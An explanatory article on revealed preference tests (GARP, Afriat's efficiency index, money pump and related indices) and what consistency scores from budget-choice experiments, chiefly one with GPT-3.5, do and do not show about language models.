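# What revealed preference efficiency scores show about the coherence of AI systems

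## Budget choices, revealed preference and the efficiency index

Revealed preference analysis is a method in economics for inferring preferences from choices. Paul Samuelson introduced it in 1938 to study consumers. From what a person buys at different prices, an economist can check whether a single stable ranking of the goods could explain all the purchases, without asking the person anything. Since 2023 researchers have run the same check on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo divide 100 points between two goods 25 times. When the goods were risky assets, the model scored 0.998 on average, out of a maximum of 1. The score measures how consistent the 25 choices were with one another, not how many were correct, since the test has no correct answers.

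### What a choice reveals

A *budget choice* is a decision about how to divide a fixed amount of money or points between goods at stated prices. The quantities bought make up a *bundle*, so the bundle (20, 40) is 20 units of good A and 40 units of good B. Goods can be sums of money as well as products. The GPT study used four pairs of goods: the payouts of two risky assets, money today and money in a month, money for oneself and money for a stranger, and meat and tomatoes.

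Each choice $t$ comes with a list of prices $p_t$ and a chosen bundle $x_t$. The cost of any bundle $x$ at those prices, written $p_t \cdot x$, is each price times its quantity, summed over the goods. Now take a bundle $x_s$ that the chooser bought on some other occasion. If $x_s$ would have cost no more than $x_t$ at the prices $p_t$, the chooser could have had it and took $x_t$ instead. Economists then call $x_t$ *directly revealed preferred* to $x_s$:

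$$p_t \cdot x_t \ge p_t \cdot x_s$$

When the inequality is strict, $x_t$ is strictly revealed preferred to $x_s$. Because $x_s$ was strictly cheaper, the chooser could have bought it plus a little more of everything, so a chooser who prefers more to less must value $x_t$ strictly above $x_s$.

Economists call a preference *indirect* when it is inferred from a chain of such comparisons. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (Kader, 2026) gives an example with three goods and three purchases. At the first prices, the chooser spends 11 on the first bundle when the second would have cost 8. At the second prices, it spends 9 on the second bundle when the third would have cost 8. The first purchase doesn't directly reveal a preference over the third bundle, which would have cost 15 at those prices, more than the budget of 11. But the chain through the second bundle ranks the first above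 the third. At the third prices, the chooser spends 15 on the third bundle when the first would have cost 12, which ranks the third above the first and completes a cycle.

The *generalized axiom of revealed preference*, GARP, rules out exactly that. If $x_t$ is revealed preferred to $x_s$, directly or through a chain (written $x_t \, R \, x_s$), then the chooser must never have bought $x_s$ when $x_t$ cost strictly less:

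$$x_t \, R \, x_s \;\Rightarrow\; p_s \cdot x_s \le p_s \cdot x_t$$

The axiom allows a chooser who faces the same budget twice to pick two different bundles on the budget line, since the chooser may be indifferent between them. With only two goods, checking pairs of choices is enough. Chen and colleagues cite a 1958 result by Rose that, in that case, checking direct comparisons is equivalent to checking chains for two closely related axioms.

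Choices are *rationalizable* when some utility function, a rule that gives every bundle a number, would produce them if the chooser always took an affordable bundle with the highest number. The function has to rise with quantity because, as *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) points out, a function that gives every bundle the same number would rationalize any data. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that choices are rationalizable in this sense if and only if they satisfy GARP.

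### Two budgets that do not fit together

A hypothetical chooser has 100 points to spend on goods A and B each time it chooses. At prices (1, 2), a unit of A costs 1 point and a unit of B costs 2, and the chooser buys 20 units of A and 40 of B, written (20, 40). At prices (2, 1), it buys (45, 10).

| | Cost of (20, 40) | Cost of (45, 10) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At prices (1, 2) | 100 (bought) | 65 |
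| At prices (2, 1) | 80 | 100 (bought) |

In the first choice, the chooser took (20, 40) when (45, 10) would have left 35 points unspent, so (20, 40) is strictly revealed preferred to (45, 10). In the second, the chooser took (45, 10) when (20, 40) would have left 20 points unspent, so (45, 10) is strictly revealed preferred to (20, 40). These choices violate GARP, and no utility function can explain both, because it would have to give each bundle a higher number than the other.

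The two choices are inconsistent with each other because this chooser puts most of its points on whichever good is more expensive. Either choice could be reasonable alone, since someone who likes B a lot might well put 80 of 100 points on it at the high price.

By contrast, a chooser who always splits the points evenly would buy (50, 25) and then (25, 50). Each bundle would have cost 125 at the other prices, which is above the budget, so the choices reveal no preference between the two bundles and GARP holds trivially. Two budgets are therefore a weak test. Chen and colleagues used 25 budgets with randomly generated prices.

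### The efficiency index

GARP is pass or fail, and one slip among 25 choices can be enough to fail. Afriat's *critical cost efficiency index*, CCEI, turns the verdict into a number between 0 and 1. The idea is to shrink every budget, on paper only, by a common factor $e$, and to count a comparison only if the other bundle fits inside the shrunken budget:

$$e \, (p_t \cdot x_t) \ge p_t \cdot x_s$$

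A smaller $e$ leaves fewer comparisons, and so fewer ways to close a cycle. At $e = 0$ no comparisons remain and any set of choices passes. The CCEI is the point up to which the choices still pass:

$$\text{CCEI} = \sup \{ e \in [0, 1] : \text{the choices satisfy GARP at } e \}$$

In the example, setting $e$ to 0.9 makes each budget count as 90. The bundles that cost 65 and 80 both still fit, and the cycle stands. At 0.79 the one that costs 80 no longer fits, so the comparison from the second choice drops out, and the comparison that remains has nothing to contradict. The switch comes at 0.80, which is the CCEI. (At exactly 0.80 the bundle that costs 80 still just fits and the violation survives. That is why the formula has a supremum, or least upper bound, where one might expect a maximum.)

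A CCEI of 0.95 means that some utility function ranks each chosen bundle above every bundle that is more than 5 percent cheaper. One can also read the shortfall from 1 as waste, because the chooser could have reached the same utility with less money. At a CCEI of 0.998, the tolerance is 0.2 points in a budget of 100. The worst cycle alone sets the score, even when there are many choices. If the example had 23 more choices that were not part of any cycle, its CCEI would still be 0.80.

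Even a score of 1 does not guarantee that GARP holds. Suppose the chooser in the example had bought 33⅓ units of each good at prices (2, 1). That bundle is where the two budget lines cross, so it costs exactly 100 at either set of prices. The first choice still reveals that (20, 40) is at least as good as this bundle, because the two tie in cost, but the second choice reveals that (20, 40) is strictly worse, so GARP fails. Shrinking the budgets by any amount removes the tie, so the CCEI is still 1. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, points out this gap and proves that a CCEI of 1 implies GARP with probability one under three main conditions: the prices come from independent continuous random draws, the chooser spends the whole budget, and each choice depends only on the prices and income of its own round. Chen and colleagues kept their random exchange rates to two decimals, which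 makes exact ties improbable but not impossible.

### Money pumps and other ways of counting

The CCEI has several relatives, and the name *efficiency score* covers all of them. Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, proposed the *money pump index*, which is the amount of money that someone could extract from a chooser who violates GARP, as a share of what the chooser spent. They picture an arbitrageur who does the reverse of the chooser. In the example, the arbitrageur buys (20, 40) at prices (2, 1) for 80 and sells it to the chooser at prices (1, 2) for 100. It buys (45, 10) at prices (1, 2) for 65 and sells it at prices (2, 1), again for 100. The index is

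$$\frac{35 + 20}{200} = 27.5\%$$

Echenique and colleagues call the arbitrageur "a fictional character", used to express the size of a violation in money. When the data contain several cycles, they take the mean or median across them. Of the 494 households whose grocery purchases they examined, 396 violated GARP at least once, but the index was typically only about 6 percent of food spending.

Both indices start from the same two gaps, 35 and 20. The money pump index adds them. The CCEI breaks the cycle at what Echenique and colleagues call its weakest link, so it uses only the smaller gap. If the chooser had spent everything on A in the second round and bought (50, 0), that bundle would have cost only 50 at the first prices. The money pump index would have risen to 35 percent, but the CCEI would have stayed at 0.80.

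The *Houtman-Maks index* is the largest share of choices that together satisfy GARP, which in the example is one of two, or 0.5. The *minimum cost index* is the smallest total of spending gaps that must be removed to eliminate every cycle, as a share of all spending. In the example, this is 20 out of 200, or 10 percent. *Testing for Rationality with Consumption Data* (Dean and Martin, 2011) introduced this index under another name, because the Houtman-Maks index does not measure how serious a violation is. The paper describes two shoppers who each spend 10 dollars twice and contradict themselves once. Both score 0.5 on the Houtman-Maks index, but removing the contradiction costs 2 dollars for one and 1 dollar for the other.

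Perfect consistency is 1 on the CCEI and the Houtman-Maks index, but 0 on the other two measures. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies all four to supermarket shoppers. In that paper, a Houtman-Maks value of 0.941 means that 94.1 percent of choices are in line with GARP, and a minimum cost value of 0.004 means a cost of 0.4 percent.

### How a language model makes a budget choice

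A language model receives text, called the *prompt*, and returns text. The prompt must contain everything the experimenter wants the model to take into account. Chat models take the prompt as a series of messages, each with a role. The *system* message sets the general behaviour, *user* messages hold the questions, and *assistant* messages normally hold the model's own earlier replies.

In the GPT-3.5 experiment, Chen and colleagues used the system message to tell the model to act as "a human decision maker" and find the "solutions that you like most" in each of 25 rounds. They also required an answer in every round, to prevent the model from replying that an AI cannot make decisions. The model sometimes refused anyway, and they excluded those cases from the analysis. They wrote the assistant message themselves and used it to state the rules: 100 points per round, an even chance that Asset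 A or Asset B pays out, and replies that give the points for A, then B. They then used user messages to ask three comprehension questions and, after those, to present the budgets.

The message in each round states the budget as the return on one point, so the prices (1, 2) become a return of 1 dollar per point in Asset A and 0.5 dollars per point in Asset B. If the model puts 20 points in A and 80 in B, it gets the bundle (20, 40), in dollars. If the two returns are swapped and it puts 90 points in A and 10 in B, it gets (45, 10). The index uses only these numbers, not any reasons the model might give for its choices.

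A model's reply usually involves some randomness. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each position, it computes a probability for every possible token, and software then draws one. The *temperature* $T$ adjusts the draw by raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results so they sum to 1. Suppose a model gives a 70 percent chance to "50" and 30 percent to "60" as the number of points for Asset A. At a temperature of 1, these probabilities stay the same. At 0.5, they become about 84 and 16 percent. At 0, the software always picks the most likely token, and the same prompt should return the same reply. Chen and colleagues set the temperature to 0 in their main runs and tried 0.5 and 1 as variations. Above 0, a set of 25 choices is one draw from the many sets the same model could have produced, so its score is also partly random.

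Experimenters also have to decide how much of the test to show the model at once. They can open a fresh conversation for each budget. The model then has no record of its other answers, and the 25 choices will be consistent only if it responds to every set of prices by something like the same rule. Or they can keep all the rounds in one conversation or one long prompt. If that text includes the model's earlier replies, a model that has written "50" and "50" three times can simply continue the pattern, and an even split in every round never violates GARP. Chen and colleagues sent their 25 rounds "continuously, without interruption" to reduce the variance in the responses. A high score from separate conversations is better evidence of a stable rule in the model, since a score from a shared one may partly reflect the text already in the prompt. Separate conversations also suit the result Andrews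 proved, which requires each choice to depend only on its own round.

Andrews also advises fixing one role for each batch of questions, such as a grocery shopper in one and an investor saving for retirement in another, and testing for consistency within each batch. A model that buys different things in different roles need not be inconsistent in any sense that matters, just as two people who buy different things at the same store need not be. Pooling the two people's purchases would still produce violations. When Dean and Martin pooled the purchases of 30 households as if one shopper had made them, they had to remove about 12 percent of spending to restore consistency, compared with an average of 0.16 percent for single households. For simulated shoppers who chose at random, pooled in the same way, the figure was only 8.12 percent.

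## What a high score proves in theory

### From consistent choices to a utility function

A perfect score gets its meaning from one half of Afriat's theorem, that choices which satisfy GARP always fit some utility function. In the fuller form Andrews uses, three conditions on a finite set of budget choices are equivalent:

1. The choices satisfy GARP.
2. There are two numbers for each choice, $u_t$ and $\lambda_t > 0$, that satisfy the *Afriat inequalities* for every pair of choices: $u_s - u_t \le \lambda_t \, p_t \cdot (x_s - x_t)$.
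3. Some continuous, concave utility function that rises with quantity rationalizes the choices. (Concave means, roughly, that further units never add more than earlier ones did.)

Here $u_t$ is the utility of the bundle $x_t$, and $\lambda_t$ is the utility one more point would have added in that round. Under the inequality, another bundle's utility can exceed $u_t$ by at most $\lambda_t$ times the extra points that bundle would have cost. If the other bundle would have cost less, its utility must be lower than $u_t$.

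Take the chooser who bought (20, 40) at prices (1, 2) and (45, 10) at prices (2, 1). The inequalities are

$$u_2 - u_1 \le -35\lambda_1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad u_1 - u_2 \le -20\lambda_2$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $0 \le -35\lambda_1 - 20\lambda_2$, which is impossible when both $\lambda$s are positive. The chooser who splits the points evenly bought (50, 25) and (25, 50), and each bundle would have cost 25 points more at the other prices. For this chooser, setting both $u$s to 0 and both $\lambda$s to 1 satisfies both inequalities, since each becomes $0 \le 25$.

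The same numbers also produce a utility function. The utility of any bundle $x$ is the lowest of the caps:

$$U(x) = \min_t \{ u_t + \lambda_t \, p_t \cdot (x - x_t) \}$$

For the even splitter and a bundle of $a$ units of A and $b$ of B, this is $\min(a + 2b, \; 2a + b) - 100$. No bundle within the budget at prices (1, 2) gets more than 0, and (50, 25) gets exactly 0. The same is true of (25, 50) at prices (2, 1).

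The theorem holds in both directions, so GARP tests everything that utility maximization implies about the data. Suppose a model passes GARP on 25 budgets but fails another check on the same 25 choices. Some utility maximizers would fail that check too, so it tests for something more than utility maximization.

### Andrews's proposal

Andrews uses this property to argue for theorems like Afriat's as a basis for evaluating AI systems. Most evaluations need labels, such as correct answers or human ratings. A GARP test needs only prices, which a program can generate, and the model's own replies. The number of questions that would exhaust a human subject is no obstacle with a language model. Other benchmarks check selected properties of rational choice, so a model can pass them and still be inconsistent in some way they overlook. A GARP test leaves no such gap for the choices it covers. (Andrews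 also suggests $1 - \text{CCEI}$ as a penalty in training.)

Andrews pairs Afriat's theorem with two others. Bruno de Finetti's theorem concerns beliefs, and shows that stated probabilities fit a single probability distribution if and only if no Dutch book exists against them. Echenique and Saito's theorem concerns choices among investments whose payoffs depend on uncertain events. It gives the exact condition under which one set of probabilities and one concave utility function for money explain all the choices. This condition is stricter than GARP, and Andrews knows of no study that has applied it to a language model.

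He acknowledges that a model that passes all of these tests has some well-defined objective, but that it could be any objective, including a terrible one. He therefore wants the tests to supplement other evaluations. The choice of axioms also matters. A strict standard such as Echenique and Saito's rules out a preference for known over unknown odds, though some people consider that preference sensible in a system that faces real uncertainty.

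### What the theorem leaves open

Many utility functions can fit the same choices. The even splitter's two purchases fit both the function above and the product $a \times b$, but the two functions can lead to different purchases on new budgets. At prices (1, 4), the product is highest at (50, 12.5), while the other function is highest when all 100 points go to A. Further budgets would rule out one of the two, but no finite number of budgets can single out one function. A perfect score on 25 budgets is therefore compatible with very different behaviour on the 26th.

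The theorem also doesn't show how the chooser arrived at its choices. The analyst calculates the utility function afterwards, and the chooser need not contain anything like it. Economists therefore say that the chooser acts *as if* it maximized the function. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, accepts revealed preference tests of language models as diagnostics of a trained system, but not as evidence that the model has the kind of stable utility function that welfare economics assumes.

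A further gap comes from the number of goods. Because checking pairs of choices is enough with two goods, the test never examines longer cycles separately. With three goods it does. Suppose a chooser with 100 points always spends everything on the good with the middle price:

| Prices of A, B, C | Bought | Cost of 50 A | Cost of 50 B | Cost of 50 C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 1, 4) | 50 A | 100 | 50 | 200 |
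| (4, 2, 1) | 50 B | 200 | 100 | 50 |
| (1, 4, 2) | 50 C | 50 | 200 | 100 |

These choices reveal a preference for A over B, B over C and C over A. No two of them conflict, but all three together have a CCEI of 0.50. The experiment with GPT-3.5 used two goods throughout, so its scores don't show whether the model would avoid cycles like this one. Andrews expects GARP tests to be harder to pass with more goods and more budgets.

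### Rules that score 1 without any weighing up

Some very simple rules satisfy GARP on every possible set of budgets. The table shows what four of them buy with 100 points.

| Rule | Bought at (1, 2) | Bought at (2, 1) | Utility function it maximizes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half the points on each good | (50, 25) | (25, 50) | $a \times b$ (Cobb-Douglas) |
| Everything on the cheaper good | (100, 0) | (0, 100) | $a + b$ (linear) |
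| Equal quantities of both | (33⅓, 33⅓) | (33⅓, 33⅓) | $\min(a, b)$ (Leontief) |
| Everything on good A | (100, 0) | (50, 0) | $a$ |

The even split maximizes the product of the two quantities. If the chooser puts $k$ points on A, that product is $k(100 - k)/(p_A p_B)$, which is largest at $k = 50$ whatever the prices are. The last function, $a$, doesn't rise with the quantity of B, but adding a small enough multiple of $b$ makes it do so without changing any choice. All four functions are extreme or special cases of the CES family, which Chen and colleagues fitted to the model's choices about money for others and about food.

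Two of the rules ignore prices. A program that replied "50 and 50" to every message without reading it would earn a CCEI of 1, and so would one that always replied "100 and 0".

Chen and colleagues saw part of this problem. They worried that GPT's decisions might be clustered at the corners or in some other area, so they also checked whether the model bought relatively less of a good when its relative price rose. They measured this with a rank correlation between the ratio of quantities and the ratio of prices, where $-1$ is a perfect response. But the even split passes this check too. Someone who always spends 50 points on each good gets fewer units of whichever good costs more, so the correlation is exactly $-1$. A correlation between prices and the *points* spent on each good would reveal the rule, because the points never change.

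GARP is permissive enough that the rule of putting everything on A passes even when it makes poor choices. Suppose A and B are assets, each with an even chance of being the one that pays out. At prices (2, 1), the rule spends 100 points on an even chance of 50 dollars, when the same points spent on B would have bought an even chance of 100 dollars. Few people would call that a good decision, but GARP treats A and B as separate goods and ignores the odds. One can tighten the test by allowing only a narrower family of utility functions, such as those that always favour a better chance of more money. Polisson and Quah (2024) point out in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* that the CCEI also works for such families. Within that family, this one choice would cap the score at 0.5, because 50 points spent on B would have bought an equally good gamble.

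### Power, and what random choice can rule out

A test that almost everyone passes is uninformative, so economists measure a test's *power*, the chance that it detects violations when the chooser is not maximizing a utility function. Power depends on what the chooser is doing instead. Economists usually follow Stephen Bronars and assume that the chooser picks a point at random on each budget line.

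With only the two budgets at prices (1, 2) and (2, 1), a random choice at (1, 2) is affordable at (2, 1) only if it puts no more than a third of the points on A, which has a probability of one third. A random choice at (2, 1) is affordable at (1, 2) with the same probability. A random chooser violates GARP only if both happen, so the test's power is one ninth, and a random chooser passes eight times out of nine. On the 25 budgets that Chen and colleagues used, 99.9 percent of simulated random choosers violated GARP.

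Chen and colleagues report two measures that build on this benchmark. *Predictive success* is the share of choosers who satisfy GARP minus the share of random choosers who do. For risky assets it was 94.9 percent for GPT and 60.8 percent for people. The *Selten score* is a chooser's CCEI minus the average CCEI of random choosers on the same budgets. For risky assets it averaged 0.279 for GPT and 0.262 for people, which implies an average CCEI of about 0.72 for random choosers. On this measure, GPT's lead over people is small compared with people's lead over random choosers.

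These numbers are good evidence that GPT was not choosing at random, but they are no evidence against a simple rule. A chooser who always splits the points evenly is certain to pass, so the test has zero power against that rule, and adding budgets doesn't help. In the economic sense, a consistent even splitter is a utility maximizer, so it is fair to conclude from a high score that the choices are consistent. The score doesn't show that the model compared the options.

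Chen and colleagues ran another power check by building 10,000 synthetic choosers, each with 25 choices drawn at random from those the GPT runs had made. Only between 7.9 and 26.3 percent of these mixtures violated GARP, depending on the goods. When they drew from the human subjects' choices instead, at least 95.4 percent violated it. People have different tastes, so a mixture of their choices is usually inconsistent. The GPT runs were so alike that choices from different runs were mostly consistent with each other. A settled preference in the model would produce this result, but so would a habit of answering such questions in a certain way.

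Random choosers can also give a misleading picture of how demanding a set of budgets is. *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (Echenique, 2021) describes a chooser with two sets of tastes, called Hyde and Jekyll. Hyde spends 98 percent of the budget on the second of three goods, and Jekyll spends 98 percent on the third. Hyde chooses first, when the third good is cheap. The CCEI is about 0.2 if the second good is cheap when Jekyll chooses, but there is no violation if the first good is cheap instead. Simulated random choice gives the same result for both designs, because they differ only in which good is cheap. A benchmark based on random choice would therefore rate the two tests as equally demanding, although only one of them detects this chooser's inconsistency.

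### What a score below 1 measures

Many empirical papers describe a CCEI of 0.8 as a consumer wasting 20 percent of their income. Echenique objects that waste means the consumer could have had the same thing for less, and that this thing cannot straightforwardly be utility, because no utility function fits the choices. Perhaps it is the bundles the consumer bought. In his example, scaled up to budgets of 100, a consumer with a CCEI of 0.80 buys (20, 40) at prices (1, 2) and (50, 0) at prices (2, 1). Buying both bundles at prices (2, 1) would have cost 180 instead of 200, a saving of 20 points. But buying each bundle at the other one's prices would have cost 130, a saving of 35 percent. He finds no reason to prefer the first calculation just because it gives 20.

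Polisson and Quah defend the index by stating its meaning more carefully. A CCEI of 0.9 means that, under some well-behaved utility function, the chooser could not have saved materially more than 10 percent in any round while reaching the same utility in that round. It also means that, under every well-behaved utility function, the chooser could have saved about 10 percent or more in at least one round. They see no "interpretive difficulties" with the index when it is read this way. Echenique himself recommends their wording, from an earlier version of the paper, so the dispute is mostly about the looser claims in applied work. The careful version describes the worst round under the most favourable utility function. For the chooser who bought (20, 40) and (45, 10), it allows an overspend of 20 points in one round and none in the other, which is 10 percent of total spending.

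His other objection is harder to answer with better wording. Researchers use the CCEI to rank choosers, and Echenique shows that the ranking can ignore how often a chooser is inconsistent. Alice and Bob each have the same two sets of tastes. Alice follows one of them in nine periods out of ten, while Bob switches every period. Most people would call Alice the more consistent of the two, but both get a CCEI of 0.8, because the index depends only on the worst cycle and they share it. (The Houtman-Maks index does separate them, at 0.9 for Alice and 0.5 for Bob.)

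In another of Echenique's examples, with four goods, the less stable chooser gets the higher CCEI. One chooser alternates between splitting its spending evenly over the first two goods and splitting it evenly over the last two. The other alternates between spending everything on the first good and everything on the third. Echenique measures instability by the distance between a chooser's two sets of spending shares. By that measure the second chooser is less stable, yet its CCEI is about 0.50, against 0.42 for the first. He concedes that the distance measure is arbitrary, though the Alice and Bob example doesn't depend on it.

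The score also doesn't change linearly with instability in this example, so a gain of 0.05 may reflect a different change in instability at 0.5 than at 0.8. All of this makes small differences between two models' scores hard to interpret. Echenique recommends reporting several indices together.

### The 0.95 cutoff

Researchers often treat a CCEI of 0.95 or more as close enough to utility maximization. Chen and colleagues excluded people and GPT runs that scored below 0.95 before estimating preferences. Echenique traces the number to Hal Varian, who borrowed it from the conventions of statistical significance. Varian gave "sentimental reasons" for it and acknowledged that it had no real basis. In *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests* (Varian, 1990), he computed violation indices for 38 consumers and found their behaviour very close to optimal.

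A CCEI of 0.95 means a tolerance of 5 points in a budget of 100. Unlike a 95 percent confidence level, it doesn't measure how often a procedure would go wrong. How often a chooser without consistent preferences would reach 0.95 depends on the budgets. On the two budgets at prices (1, 2) and (2, 1), at least eight out of nine random choosers reach it. On 25 random budgets, where random choosers average about 0.72, reaching it is much harder. A cutoff based on random choosers' scores would be more defensible, for example the score that only 5 percent of them exceed on the same budgets, although the four simple rules would still pass it.

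### Perfect scores that hide a violation

GARP violations that the CCEI misses because of an exact tie are more common in experiments than one might think, according to a 2015 paper by Murphy and Banerjee that Echenique cites. Andrews proves that random prices rule them out. With two goods, the prices at which a bundle chosen in one round would cost exactly the whole budget in another round form a line in the plane of possible prices. If the other round's prices are drawn independently from a continuous distribution, they land on that line with probability zero. Without ties, every comparison in a cycle has some slack, so shrinking the budgets slightly leaves the cycle in place, and the CCEI must be below 1.

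The guarantee no longer holds if a model can see earlier rounds, because it could then choose a bundle to suit the prices in those rounds. A simple precaution is to report both the index and whether GARP holds.

### Who the chooser is

As Rawat notes, the classical theory, which includes Afriat's theorem, assumes a single agent facing explicit budgets, and applying it to a language model takes some translation. An experimenter studying a person knows whose choices to pool, but with a language model there are at least three candidates for the agent: the model itself, the model together with a particular prompt, or the persona that the prompt describes.

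The decision can change the score substantially. Suppose a model plays one persona who spends everything on A and another who spends everything on B. Each scores 1 on any set of budgets, but if one choice from each is pooled, the score depends on which persona faces which prices. If each has 100 points, and the B persona chooses at prices (1, 2) and the A persona at prices (2, 1), they buy (0, 50) and (50, 0). Each bundle would have cost only 50 points in the round where the other was chosen, so the pooled CCEI is 0.50. If the personas swap budgets, they buy (100, 0) and (0, 100). Neither bundle was affordable in the other round, so the pooled score is 1.

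Andrews treats a role as part of the chooser, so a model may choose differently in different roles without counting as inconsistent. But he pools its answers to paraphrases of the same problem into one data set, where any violation counts against the model, because a paraphrase leaves the options unchanged, while a role may change whose preferences the model is supposed to express. In practice, roles and paraphrases can be hard to tell apart. An instruction to "think like a careful investor" could be a role, or just another way of asking for a good decision.

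Chen and colleagues instructed GPT-3.5 to act as a human decision maker, so their scores strictly apply only to GPT-3.5 under that instruction. The scores could reflect the model's own preferences or a competent imitation of a consistent person. A GARP test can't distinguish the two, because both would produce the same bundles. To test whether the model itself is the chooser, researchers would have to pool its answers across many prompts. Even then, a failure wouldn't show whether the model lacks stable preferences or was only imitating different people.

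## Experiments that give language models budgets to spend

Chen and colleagues describe their experiment as the first study of GPT's economic rationality, and later experiments have largely copied its design. For each of the four pairs of goods, they gave GPT-3.5-Turbo 25 budgets and repeated this 100 times, which produced 10,000 choices. They also gave the tasks to 347 people, in nearly the same words, to compare their scores with GPT's.

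### GPT-3.5 and people on the same tasks

In each round, Chen and colleagues gave the model two returns per point, both between 0.1 and 1 and at least one of them 0.5 or higher. Before the main runs, they tried each comprehension question 25 times, and the model always answered correctly. One question was whether 90 points in an asset that returns 0.8 dollars per point could pay 72 dollars.

The human participants were a representative US sample recruited in July 2023 through Prolific, a website that supplies paid study participants. More than 110 did the baseline version of the tasks, and the rest did versions with different wording or a different answer format. Each person made 100 decisions. The median session lasted 30.5 minutes, or about 18 seconds per decision, including time spent on the instructions. Everyone received $6, and one person in 30 also received a bonus that normally depended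 on one of their decisions. The choices between meat and tomatoes were hypothetical.

| Goods | Mean CCEI, GPT | Mean CCEI, people | No violation, GPT | No violation, people | Demand correlation, GPT | Demand correlation, people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two risky assets | 0.998 | 0.980 | 95% | 60.9% | −0.984 | −0.826 |
| Today and in a month | 0.997 | 0.985 | 89% | 79.1% | −0.966 | −0.788 |
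| Self and stranger | 0.997 | 0.967 | 81% | 52.2% | −0.951 | −0.681 |
| Meat and tomatoes | 0.999 | 0.963 | 92% | 43.5% | −0.992 | −0.673 |

(The people's pass rates are their predictive success plus the 0.1 percent of random choosers who pass. For the demand correlation, −1 is a perfect response to prices.)

GPT's mean score is higher than people's for every pair of goods, and Chen and colleagues find each difference significant at the 1 percent level. The differences are small, at most 3.6 points in a budget of 100. The pass rates are further apart because many people made one or two minor slips that barely lowered their CCEI. GPT's failures were also mild. Its overall mean with risky assets was 0.998, so the five runs with a violation must have averaged about 0.96.

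These people were fairly consistent compared with those in the earlier human studies that Chen and colleagues collected, where average CCEIs ranged from 0.81 to 0.99, with a mean of 0.918. Even so, someone who makes 100 decisions at this pace, for a one-in-30 chance of a bonus, will probably be careless now and then, so some of the gap may reflect human inattention rather than less settled preferences.

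### A hundred runs of one model

The significance tests treat each GPT run as a separate subject. But a hundred runs at temperature 0 use the same model and instructions, so with the same prices they should have produced nearly identical results, whereas a hundred people differ in taste, arithmetic and attention.

The prices almost certainly varied between runs. Chen and colleagues write that GPT, the human subjects and the simulated random choosers all faced randomly generated budgets, and they calculate the random-choice benchmark separately for each one's budgets. That would be unnecessary if every run had used the same budgets. Different prices would also explain why some runs contained violations and most did not.

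The experiment is therefore closer to one subject tested on 100 lists of prices. This makes the average of 0.998 a reliable estimate of how GPT-3.5 would score on another list in the same format. The small p-values come from comparing one model's variation across price lists with variation across people. They don't extend to other models or instructions, because the baseline has only one of each.

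### The same tastes for every pair of goods

Chen and colleagues also estimated what preferences would best fit the choices. They fitted a CES utility function with two parameters, in which $y$ and $z$ are the quantities of the first and second good:

$$U(y, z) = \big( \alpha y^{\rho} + (1 - \alpha) z^{\rho} \big)^{1/\rho}$$

The function for risk and time has a slightly different form, but it ranks bundles in the same way. The weight $\alpha$ is the importance of the first good, and 0.5 means the two goods count equally. For risky assets, the first good is whichever asset has the higher payout in that round. The curvature $\rho$ determines how strongly the chooser responds to prices. At $\rho = 1$ and equal weights, the chooser spends the whole budget on the cheaper good. As $\rho$ approaches 0, the share of spending on each good becomes constant across prices, and for very negative values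 the chooser buys nearly equal quantities of the two goods.

The parameters are hard to picture, so the last two columns of the table convert them into points. They show how many of 100 points the fitted chooser would put on the first good if a point bought either 0.2 units of that good or 0.8 units of the other. For risky assets, they show the points on the asset with the lower return.

| Goods | GPT: weight, curvature | People: weight, curvature | GPT: points | People: points |
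| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two risky assets | 0.508, 0.488 | 0.618, 0.335 | 20 | 19 |
| Today and in a month | 0.504, 0.466 | 0.513, 0.981 | 24 | 0 |
| Self and stranger | 0.512, 0.520 | 0.735, 0.330 | 20 | 70 |
| Meat and tomatoes | 0.501, 0.491 | 0.583, 0.386 | 21 | 42 |

People's choices depend on what the goods are. On the pooled estimates, they keep 70 points for themselves even when a stranger would get four times as much from each point, but when the goods are money today and money in a month, they take the better return. GPT's fitted choices are nearly the same in all four rows. They also hardly vary between runs. The standard deviation of the fitted weight on meat is 0.005 across GPT runs and 0.236 across people.

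Chen and colleagues interpret the estimates as preferences, and conclude that GPT is more patient than people, cares more about others and likes meat less. They may be right, but it would be surprising if it had the same attitude to risk, delay, other people and food. A simpler explanation is that GPT-3.5 applied one rule to the two numbers in the message and largely ignored what they referred to.

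### Dividing the points in proportion to the returns

A model would produce these estimates if it divided the points in the same ratio as the stated returns. At returns of 0.8 and 0.2, it would put 80 points on the first good and 20 on the second. This rule is an inference from the published estimates, and Chen and colleagues don't propose it.

The rule turns out to be exact utility maximization. Suppose a point returns $m$ units of good A or $n$ units of good B, and the chooser puts $k$ points on A. The sum of the square roots of the two quantities is

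$$\sqrt{km} + \sqrt{(100 - k)n}$$

This sum is largest where one more point on either good would add the same amount:

$$\sqrt{\frac{m}{k}} = \sqrt{\frac{n}{100 - k}} \quad \Longrightarrow \quad \frac{k}{100 - k} = \frac{m}{n} \quad \Longrightarrow \quad k = \frac{100\,m}{m + n}$$

The last expression is the proportional split. The sum of square roots ranks bundles the same way as the fitted utility function when $\alpha$ and $\rho$ are both 0.5. A program that did only this calculation each round would score 1 on any set of budgets, without any information about what the goods were. Its demand correlation would be exactly −1, because the ratio of the quantities is the square of the ratio of the returns. Fitting the utility function to its choices would give 0.5 for both parameters for every pair of goods.

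Three of GPT's replies from the comprehension stage also fit the rule, one exactly and two closely. For three of the four pairs of goods, Chen and colleagues asked the model how it would allocate its points at returns of 0.8 and 0.2, and why. In the examples they print, it divided the points 80 to 20 between itself and a stranger, 75 to 25 between today and next month, and 70 to 30 between meat and tomatoes. The reasons it gave are less helpful. For example, it justified the 70 points on meat partly by saying that meat is more expensive, although each point bought four times as much meat as tomato.

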